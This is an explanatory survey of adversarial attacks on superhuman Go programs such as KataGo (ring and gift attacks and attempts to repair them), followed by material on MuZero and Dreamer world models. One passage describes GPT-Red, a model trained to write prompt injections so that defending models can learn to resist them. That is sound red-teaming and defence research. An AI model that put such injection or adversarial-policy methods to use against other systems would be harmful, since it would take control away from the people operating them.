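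Shin Jin-seo's wins were still impressive. 观察者网 cites Chosun Ilbo, which pointed out that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. But his wins aren't evidence of brittleness, since KataGo started each game well behind and Shin won by playing well. Pelrine is a much weaker player, yet he could give a KataGo program nine stones and win. The contrast is very large, but the two programs and their settings were different, so the results don't measure the size of the weakness exactly.

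The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) also describes a habit that may help explain why the ring attack went unnoticed for so long. When a strong program leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents tend to assume it has already calculated a reply, so they avoid a fight. That is usually sensible, but in a ring attack the group really is in danger, and the attacker has to go after it despite the program's reputation.

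### Ke Jie on "playing the fool"

In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, discussed the weakness in a livestream. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he now thinks a person can beat the best programs by pretending to be an idiot. He called this exploiting a bug, not real strength, and said it works even when the program receives nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about it.

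The nine-stone claim matches what Pelrine did, but playing badly is not enough to beat KataGo reliably. Wang and colleagues tested several simple programs against it, including one that made random legal moves and one that played randomly near the edge. The edge player won 45 per cent of its games as White when KataGo had no search, but none of these programs did well once KataGo had at least four visits per move. The ring attack looks foolish for much of the game, but the attacker has to build the right shape, close the wall in time and keep enough of the remaining board to win.

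Nobody has tested the attack on AlphaGo, and 三言财经 uses its name for strong Go programs in general. AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, since the attack has worked on several programs that combine neural networks and tree search in a similar way. The attack on a copy of AlphaZero makes some kind of weakness more likely still, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero misjudged rings. Ke Jie might have won with the strategy in 2017, but the evidence doesn't justify his certainty.

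## Attempts to repair the weakness in Go programs

KataGo loses to the ring attack because it misjudges one recognisable kind of position, so the obvious repair is to train it on more of those positions. KataGo's developer, David Wu, began doing this soon after the attack became known, and other researchers have since tried more elaborate repairs. Training on known attacks usually stops them, but so far a newly trained adversary has always been able to beat the repaired program.

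### KataGo's training on rings

Rings seldom arise in self-play, so Wu set up ring positions by hand, modelled on the adversary's games, and had KataGo play against itself from there. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games began this way from December 2022. Players online found more kinds of ring that KataGo misplayed. Wu added those too, and the share of games with prepared starting positions grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

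KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1 per cent), according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with records of the games. The 2022 network, also without search, had lost every game. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reported that the weakness remained after this repair. After further training against the May 2023 network, the adversary won 47 per cent of its games against it at 4,096 visits.

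Tseng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original attack, tested two later networks with more than twice as much of this special training. They trained the adversary again, and it won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. After another round of training, the adversary beat the May 2024 network in 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. Its rings are larger and more oblong than those in the original attack.

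At 4,096 visits, the adversaries' win rate rose from 47 to 65 to 75 per cent as KataGo trained on more rings. Each figure comes from a different adversary with its own amount of training, so the rise partly reflects how well each attack went and doesn't show that the training made KataGo worse. All three figures are below the 97 per cent that the original adversary achieved against the unrepaired program, and Tseng and colleagues think the repair may have narrowed the range of attacks that work.

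### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use rings. They took an early copy of the original adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. This adversary won 91 per cent of its games against the network at 512 visits, although they estimate that the network is superhuman from 64 visits. The attack took 6 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training.

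The attack relies on the superko rule, an extension of the ko rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids this because it would restore the board to its position before KataGo added the stone. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that one of its dead groups then comes back to life.

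KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. But at the moment of the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away. The rule hardly ever affects a normal game, so training probably did little to teach the network to anticipate it. The gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the rule.

Extra search helps much more against the gift attack than against rings, presumably because the damage follows within a few moves. Still, the gift attack shows that training on rings can leave unrelated mistakes uncorrected. Wu also added gift positions to KataGo's training in February 2024.

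### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu wants KataGo to stay as strong as possible in normal games, so he uses few prepared positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for a more thorough repair. Starting with the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the original adversary until its win rate levelled off. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and kept alternating for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

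KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against each new adversary at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the adversaries played very badly by normal standards. The repair also weakened KataGo's play. With 4,096 visits each, the unrepaired 2022 network beat the final version in 66 per cent of games.

The last adversary in the series still won 42 per cent of its games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. All the adversaries used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and especially the shape of the small group inside them. These differences are subtle to a person and make the attack no harder to stop, yet what KataGo learned about one variation did not reliably carry over to the next.

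The more important test used a fresh adversary, which started from the early copy and had never played the versions from the first eight rounds. Its training took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the repaired KataGo and its opponents, yet it won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, so the repair did help when KataGo could search more.

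*Iterated adversarial training* describes how the fresh adversary gets KataGo to build bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a small gap. These connections are normally efficient and strong, but they become dangerous when the stones later form a ring. In one position that Tseng and colleagues show, KataGo fills its own last liberty. A person could avoid the loss by playing almost anywhere else.

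Nine rounds may have been too few. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many rounds the researchers could run. Since KataGo learns to resist a fixed attack with fairly little computing, Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it fully. Building that collection would require a way of finding attacks that uses much less computing.

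### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack use, or probably use, convolutional networks. If Wu is right that these networks misjudge rings because they pass information from point to point, a vision transformer might avoid the mistake, because it lets every part of the board exchange information with every other part in a single layer.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a 16-layer vision transformer using only games it played against itself, so it could not have copied the error from another program's games. They estimate that with 32,768 visits the program plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

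The original adversary had never played the transformer-based program but still beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. With further training, an adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness.

The network's architecture still seems to matter somewhat. Tseng and colleagues cite a separate study in which a network with both convolutional and transformer layers handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional network of similar size, though it still made mistakes. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

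### Three definitions of robustness

A program that plays Go imperfectly will always lose to some opponent, so a useful definition of robustness must require less than perfect play. Tseng and colleagues propose three such definitions.

Human robustness compares the program's worst mistakes with what a person would do. A program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if an observer who knows everything about a game could never find moves where a person of ordinary skill, taking over from the program, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The word "intentionally" excludes better results that come from luck. For example, beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can spoil an attack by accident, but they lose this protection as they improve.

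None of the repaired programs meets this standard. An amateur who took over at the right moment could capture the small group inside the ring, or avoid making the gift. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten the unrepaired programs, reproduced several of the attacks by hand.

Training-compute robustness is the least computing anyone needs to train a successful adversary. For a program π and a chosen level p, it is

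$$C_p(\pi) = \min\big\{\text{cost of training } \pi_{\text{adv}} \;:\; P(\pi_{\text{adv}} \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p\big\}$$

where the adversary may use no more computing per move than π. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit. At p = 0.5, this limit is never higher than the cost of training π itself, because a copy of π would win half the games. The attack on the May 2024 network lowers it to about 9 per cent of that cost.

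Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. The table shows the adversaries' win rates at three amounts of search, and the computing used for each attack as a share of that used to train the victim.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, unrepaired | original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
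| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | last adversary in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

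The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the attack built on. That earlier training accounts for most of the very high figure for the attack on the transformer, which had itself trained for only 563 days on a V100 graphics processor. The additional training for that attack used about 73 per cent as much compute as training the transformer. The original attack appears as 10 per cent instead of the earlier 14 because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher figure for KataGo's training compute.

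By a rough calculation, extra search helps much less against the larger ring than against an ordinary opponent. The KataGo project estimates on its training site that doubling the program's speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo points, and going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits doubles the search four times. By the Elo formula, an ordinary opponent that won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits should win only about 1 to 9 per cent at 65,536, but the adversary still won 56 per cent. The project's estimate comes from games with hundreds of visits, and extra search probably adds less at higher visit counts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

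### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Wu does not consider the problem solved. In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But it still misjudges some rings, and no one knows how to make a neural network reliable in all such positions.

Nobody seems to have published a trained attack on the newer networks, so their exact weakness is unknown. KataGo's site rates a network from March 2026 highest, but the ratings don't measure this weakness because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which seldom try to build rings.

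KataGo's release notes from April 2025 to May 2026 list no repair aimed at rings. An optional feature from October 2025 deals with blind spots in general. If a user analysing a game plays through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program can use that discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position. This doesn't help in a real game, because KataGo would already have made the mistake by the time it found the move.

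The project has also begun to use transformers. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for the May release, announced experimental support for training them, and the project released finished transformer networks in August. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, says they misread complicated fights less often. That may well be true, but the company gives no results for rings. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a transformer alone won't remove the weakness, although KataGo's new networks are probably much stronger than the one they tested.

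### Whether self-play is at fault

Since convolution cannot be the only cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a copy of KataGo with the same flaws rarely exploits its misjudgment of a ring. This would also explain why programs from different developers share the weakness, since the open-source ones all learned mainly by self-play.

However, these programs also all combine a deep neural network with tree search, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning in general could be responsible. The repaired versions of KataGo also count against a simple version of their explanation, that the programs only lacked hostile opponents. During the nine rounds, KataGo played many games against opponents that attacked its rings, and it still failed on new variations.

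In the Go Magic interview, Wu puts more weight on how networks learn. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, which means the player will eventually have to fill it to save some stones. This rule of thumb fails for a ring-shaped group called a two-headed dragon, which can live with two eyes that both look false. The network has been trained on few such groups, so it evaluates them as it would ordinary ones.

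People also find this shape confusing at first, but Wu says they usually understand it after a few examples. A network seems to need examples of many separate combinations of ring size, number of liberties, size of any eyes, and whether there is a ko. There are too many to cover by hand.

The two explanations complement each other. Self-play may explain why rings are so rare in training, and slow generalisation may explain why adding some of them isn't enough. A good test would be to train an equally strong Go program by a different method and attack it with a similar budget. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego that aims for a strategy no opponent can exploit. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a superhuman Go program.

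### Two related results from 2026

A result from OpenAI suggests that training against an adversary can generalise better than it did in Go. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections, instructions that an attacker places in a message, web page or other text to take control of an AI model that reads it. The attacking model earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defending models earned one when they resisted it and finished their task. The two sides had different goals, so this training is closer to the nine rounds in Go than to KataGo's games against itself, although Wallace and colleagues call it self-play.

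In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as each Go adversary settled on one kind of ring. Training against many defenders produced more varied attacks. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each set that the researchers had held back from its training, and 89 per cent in the best case. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could try its attacks on the model and revise them, but fewer than 4 per cent succeeded.

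This doesn't show that the same approach would repair KataGo. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, whereas the decisive test in Go was to train a new adversary against the finished program. Before that test, KataGo also looked safe against all the earlier adversaries. The tasks are also very different, because a language model can resist many injections by following one general rule, to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, while a Go program has to work out exactly which group will run out of liberties first. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

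In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for self-play. Kujur trained agents on small poker games and simple grid games, then let an attacker remove some of their legal actions. In the largest poker game, a DQN agent lost 0.09 points per hand normally, 0.63 when actions were removed at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which ones to remove. In a smaller poker game, performance did not recover after another 15,000 hands of training under the same restrictions.

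Kujur concludes that self-play agents are brittle, but removing a player's best options also makes the game harder. In the smallest poker game, a player has only two actions at each decision, so removing one leaves no choice. In another, an agent trained from scratch under the restrictions lost 2.71 points per hand, about the same as the 2.65 lost by an agent that had first learned the normal game. Even the best possible play may therefore lose under the restrictions, and Kujur does not compare the agents with it.

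The evidence that self-play makes the damage worse is also weak. In the smallest game, the agent lost 0.975 points per hand when its opponent kept learning and 0.841 when the opponent stayed fixed, but the uncertainty is larger than the difference. In the ring attack, KataGo keeps all its legal moves, including the ones that would save the ring.

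## Agents that learn a model of the game and plan with it

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, which its programmers supplied, and DQN does not search at all. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019 and published in *Nature* in 2020, learns its own model of a game from experience and searches with it. It is the strongest evidence that deep reinforcement learning can produce agents that look ahead without being given the rules. It is less clear how much looking ahead helps in unfamiliar situations, because a learned model can be accurate for the states an agent usually reaches and wrong for others.

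### How MuZero works

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which uses a neural network for all three. MuZero still receives a list of the legal moves in the current position. Deeper in the search it has only the network's predictions, and the search may continue past the end of the game.

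The network consists of three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function h turns recent observations o into an internal state s⁰. In Atari, h receives the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function g predicts the reward r and the next internal state from an internal state and a possible action a. The prediction function f takes any internal state and produces a policy p and a value v, much like the two outputs of KataGo's network. The number of imagined steps is k. To try out "left, left, fire", MuZero applies g three times without seeing another screen, so k reaches 3.

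Many earlier learned models tried to predict future images, which uses a lot of capacity on details that may not matter. MuZero does not have to reconstruct the screen. Its internal states only have to lead to good predictions of rewards, values and the policy, so they need not contain anything like a ball or a paddle.

MuZero's search works like AlphaZero's, but with internal states in place of board positions. Because Atari games award points during play, it also adds up the predicted rewards on each path. For example, suppose two imagined actions bring rewards of 0 and 1 and lead to a state with a value of 3.0. With MuZero's Atari discount factor of 0.997, the path is worth 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 3.0, or about 3.98. MuZero uses 50 visits per decision in Atari and 800 in board games, and it favours the actions the search visited most.

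For training, the program takes a stretch of an earlier game, encodes the situation at its start, and applies g five times using the actions the agent really took. At each step it compares the predictions with what happened:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Each ℓ measures the gap between a prediction and its target. The reward's target is the real reward u. The policy's target π, the value's target z and the last term work as in KataGo's training, except that in Atari z is the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those.

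Training adjusts all three functions together, so g learns to produce whatever internal states make f's predictions accurate. But g learns only from actions the agent took. If the agent never tries an action in a given situation, the loss doesn't directly correct the model's prediction of what would follow.

### MuZero's results in Go and Atari

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although its network used less computation per position. Its searches during training took about a tenth of a second. When Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed up to ten seconds per move, its play kept improving about as much as that of AlphaZero, which searched using the real rules. This suggests that the learned model was reliable beyond the short searches used in training, since its errors should otherwise have spoiled the longer ones.

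In Atari, MuZero reached a median human-normalised score of 2,041 per cent after 20 billion frames, or more than ten years of play. It beat R2D2, a model-free agent and the previous best, in 42 of 57 games. A version that reran its search on old games with the latest network reached 731 per cent after 200 million frames. In Frostbite, where DQN had reached 6 per cent of the human score in 2015, MuZero scored about 631,000 points, roughly 146 times the human score of 4,335.

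It fell short of the human score in six games:

| Game | Random play | Human | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0.4 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 15,300 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,968 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 57 |

MuZero also scored 0 in Tennis, but a Tennis score is the difference in points between the players, so its 0 was better than the human's score of about −8. In Montezuma's Revenge, search doesn't help until the agent finds its first reward. If no game in the training data contains a reward, the model learns to predict zero reward for every sequence of moves, and the search has no basis for choosing among them. MuZero's score of 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, like DQN's, shows low skill rather than brittleness.

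Schrittwieser and colleagues also started test games from positions in human play, as in the test where DQN's score on Asterix fell below that of random play. MuZero's Asterix score barely changed, from 998,425 to 985,802, and in most games it did about as well as before relative to the human level. This robustness may have little to do with planning, because Ape-X, a model-free agent, also kept most of its Asterix score, which fell from 313,305 to 283,180.

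### Dreamer and its imagined games

The Dreamer agents practise inside a learned model instead of searching with it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. Its world model compresses each screen into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game continues. Unlike MuZero's model, it is also trained to reconstruct the screen from the code.

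Each practice sequence starts from a situation in a stored game. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and the world model predicts what they lead to for 16 steps. Another network, the critic, estimates the return at each step. The return that the actor tries to increase is then

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big[(1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big]$$

where r is the predicted reward and v the critic's estimate. The factor c is 0 if the game has ended and 1 if it continues. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the calculation relies on the rest of the imagined sequence instead of the critic. In the real game, the actor chooses its actions immediately, with no lookahead. DreamerV3 therefore plans only in the sense that its policy has learned from predicted futures.

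Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the screen, and less on learning to predict rewards and values. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, and it outscored MuZero on Atari after 200 million frames with a fraction of the computation.

DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, where finding a diamond means collecting or making a series of 12 items, including several tools. Every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, so an agent cannot memorise a route. All the DreamerV3 agents found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, without any human examples. None of the other agents in the comparison found one. The result counts agents that found a diamond during training, so it does not show how reliably they could find another. As in earlier studies, the researchers also made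 blocks easier to break, since breaking them normally requires holding a key down for a long time.

The latest version, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained its world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The agent then learned to imitate the players and improved its policy inside the world model. In 1,000 test games of up to an hour each, it found diamonds in 0.7 per cent and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29 per cent.

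Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 is still far below human level. But it did better with practice inside the model than with imitation alone, especially on the hardest items. This suggests that the model correctly predicts much of what matters in the game.

### What the search contributes

A program that searches may owe its high score to something other than the search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing parts of MuZero's search. It used eight tasks: Ms. Pac-Man, HERO, a small version of Pac-Man called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board, and three tasks in which the agent controls a simulated body.

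MuZero normally uses search to provide targets for the policy to imitate and to choose actions during both training and testing. The table gives median scores across the eight tasks, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100 per cent.

| Purpose of the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (the agent looks one step ahead to compute its training targets) | 46.7% |
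| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Actions during training | 66.7% |
| Training targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| All three purposes | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore comes during training. Without search in the test, the agent kept about 90 per cent of its performance, because the policy had already learned from the search's choices. The exceptions were Go and one of the body-control tasks, where search during the test mattered a lot. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that more search made MuZero much stronger in Go, while in Atari the benefit stopped growing at around 100 visits and the policy played well without any search.

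The search didn't have to be deep either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps during training, performance hardly changed on most tasks, and even in Sokoban and Go it fell less than one might expect. They suggest that many popular test games may not require much careful reasoning. Their Go agent played on a small board against an opponent of strong amateur level, so the results don't show that two steps would be enough for superhuman play.

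Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real game, which made every prediction of the next state correct. This raised the median score by only about two percentage points. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the real game contains information that the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

MuZero performed badly with breadth-first search, even when it used the real game. Breadth-first search tries every action before looking further ahead, whereas MuZero's usual search concentrates on actions to which the policy output gives high probability. In Sokoban the player has five possible actions, so five visits are enough to try each one. An agent that then chose the action with the highest estimated value did much worse than one that followed its policy without searching. The value output was unreliable after actions the agent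 would rarely take, because it was trained mainly on situations that the agent's own choices led to. KataGo's trouble with rings is similar, since its search has the exact rules but its network evaluates the positions inaccurately.

In the experiment most relevant to brittleness, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 visits, after which scores dropped sharply. Searching with the real game helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. But scores still levelled off well below those of an agent trained on the test mazes, and they started to fall at 3,125 visits.

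Better planning alone was therefore not enough to make these agents play well in a new maze. Hamrick and colleagues point out that search needs good value and policy outputs to guide it, but if those outputs already work in new mazes, the agent may not need a model.

### Judging unfamiliar actions

Hamrick and colleagues measured scores, which do not reveal how accurate the model itself was. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested its predictions directly. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three games: Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, Lunar Lander and Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the rewards r that the real game would give with the rewards r̂ that the model predicted:

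$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

When the agent followed its own policy, the model's predictions were almost perfect a few steps ahead, and the errors grew with each further step. He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its rewards.

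No sensible player would choose some of these sequences, so the researchers also used each agent's model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because a search can't reliably find a better way of playing if the model evaluates it inaccurately. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only the next five steps.

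He and colleagues then let MuZero search without guidance from its policy output. They also removed the value output, so the search had to rely on rewards predicted by the model. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, restoring the policy's guidance helped much more with the learned model than with the real game. Guidance saves time in either case, but with a learned model it also keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model can predict. In Breakout, guidance made no more difference with the learned model than with the real game, so the model may not be why unguided search failed there.

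He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model mainly helps the network represent values and policies more powerfully, and does little to help it discover better ones. That may be true of Atari, but it is hard to reconcile with Go, where MuZero gained as much from longer searches as AlphaZero did. He and colleagues also studied only three games, all much simpler than Go, and they warn against applying their results to agents that train their models differently.

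MuZero shows that an agent can learn to look ahead from raw observations, and search clearly improves training. Search also makes a finished agent stronger at Go, but it helps only slightly in most Atari games. Neither study supports the claim that planning lets an agent cope with situations unlike those in its training. The six agents that Blüml and colleagues tested on simplified Atari games were all model-free, so the results don't show whether MuZero would do better when the cars in Freeway stop.

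### Strong agents with weak models

Models that reconstruct the screen can also be unreliable, even when the agents that learned with them play well. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* examines DreamerV3 and four other agents that learn from imagined games. After training each agent for about two hours of play, the researchers froze its world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. They tested each new policy in real Pong, where the worst possible score is −21.

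| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the differences are large. A wider test on 26 Atari games showed a similar pattern, with the new policies doing worse than the originals in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent. This test left out DIAMOND because it would have required too much compute.

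The researchers saw some of the errors when they let a separately trained PPO agent play inside the frozen models. The ball vanished, reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off a paddle. When the original agents played inside their own models, the images looked consistent. A model can therefore seem accurate as long as the player behaves as it did in training.

In normal training, this matters less because the agent keeps returning to the real game. If it starts to rely on a false prediction, its next real games will include situations that correct the model. A new policy trained inside a frozen model gets no such correction. But the lack of correction cannot be the whole explanation. When the researchers froze the models partway through training and let the original policies keep learning, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not.

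The ball's small size may be another cause. Training rewards the model for getting the whole image right, and a missing ball changes very few pixels. When the researchers added a separate penalty for errors in the ball's pixels, policies trained inside four of the five models improved by about 6 to 12 points, but the best still averaged only −1.0.

Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft shows that a policy can improve inside a frozen model. Its model had far more data, from many different players, and its policy started from imitation instead of from scratch. The training also penalised the policy for moving too far from human behaviour, which probably kept it in situations the model could predict.

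Hafner and colleagues tested this model by having a person play inside it. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model. In that earlier model, the player would place a few blocks and large structures that nobody had built would appear. Dreamer 4's model follows the player's actions more accurately, but it can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change.

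### Changed rewards and new rules

If only the reward in a game changes, an agent with a good model should be able to replan quickly. The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test measures this by changing the reward in one part of a task. Ideally, an agent that has discovered the change there would adjust its behaviour throughout the task.

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) reports that MuZero adapted much better than a standard model-free method in Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car must climb a hill. MuZero still fell well short of what a good model would allow. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes the same work more harshly, saying it showed that MuZero could not adapt effectively even on simple tasks. The 2020 paper suggests that tying a model closely to the agent's own behaviour may speed up learning on one task but make it harder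 to adjust to a change.

Part of the problem can be fixed. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, keeps training on stored experiences, and those from before the change contradict the new ones. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) presents a memory that discards old experiences close to new ones and keeps the rest. With this memory and suitable settings, DreamerV2 adapted to the change.

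*Before We Adapt* (2026) tests two agents with learned models, training each in one arrangement of rooms and then testing it in others without further training. How well the models' predictions carried over depended strongly on how the observations described the rooms. When the whole layout shifted, the rules and the arrangement of the walls stayed the same, so any loss came from how the model represented them. This result fits Derstroff and colleagues' finding that giving Atari agents relative positions made them much less brittle. New layouts were a less fair test, because some observations gave the agent's position but not the location of the new walls.

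Dreamer 4 was more successful in new surroundings, as long as it had seen them on video. Hafner and colleagues trained a version on recordings from all three of Minecraft's worlds but included the players' keyboard and mouse inputs for only one, the Overworld. In the other two, which look very different, it still predicted the effects of the inputs about 76 to 80 per cent as well as a model trained with all the inputs. A version trained only on the Overworld produced poor images of the Nether, one of the other worlds.

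Learning entirely new rules is harder. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* using ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which players have to work out both the rules and the goal. They counted how many times each of 69 rules in 20 games had to take effect before a model could predict it. One rule, for example, was that a certain tile rotates any object placed on it.

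They scored only the parts of the image that a rule changed. Copying the previous image gets 98.8 per cent of all cells right, so an overall score would hide almost every mistake, just as it would hide mistakes about the small ball in Pong. They counted a rule as learned once the model's average accuracy so far reached 70 per cent and stayed there.

The researchers first trained their own model, WARC, on other ARC-AGI-3 games. When they then froze its weights, it learned few of the rules in a new game. When they updated its weights after every action, it learned half the rules within 36 exposures and 62 per cent within 100. DreamerV3's model stayed far behind, even though they also updated it after every action.

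After learning from one recording of a game's first level, WARC could also predict the results of moves that the recording didn't contain, so it had not just memorised what it saw. On the second level, its predictions for key presses were only slightly worse, but its predictions for mouse clicks were much worse. Onoda and colleagues also combined WARC with a simple program that explores each game systematically. Adding WARC tripled the program's official score for solving games in few actions, and most of the gain came from WARC's updates during play.

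## Looking inside networks for plans and concepts

Two agents with the same score can choose their actions for different reasons. Changing the game exposes this only if the agents respond differently to that particular change. Researchers can also look inside the networks to check, for instance, whether a Breakout agent's internal activity contains the position of the ball, or whether a chess program's contains its next few moves.

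A network can contain information without using it. Researchers usually look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from the network's internal activity. If a probe can read the ball's position, this may only mean that the first few layers preserved the image of the ball. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore compare the probe with one that receives only the raw input, or with one attached to an untrained network. To show that the agent uses the information, they have to alter the internal activity and check that the agent's behaviour changes to match. The study that found unusual activity in KataGo's layer 26 did not include this test.

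### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that affect an agent's decision. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring the screen. They blur a small area of the current image I around the point (i, j), which gives a new image I′, and measure how far the network's outputs for the actions, π, move:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

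Repeating this across the screen shows where a blur has the largest effect. The same calculation for the value output shows which areas affect the agent's estimate of its return.

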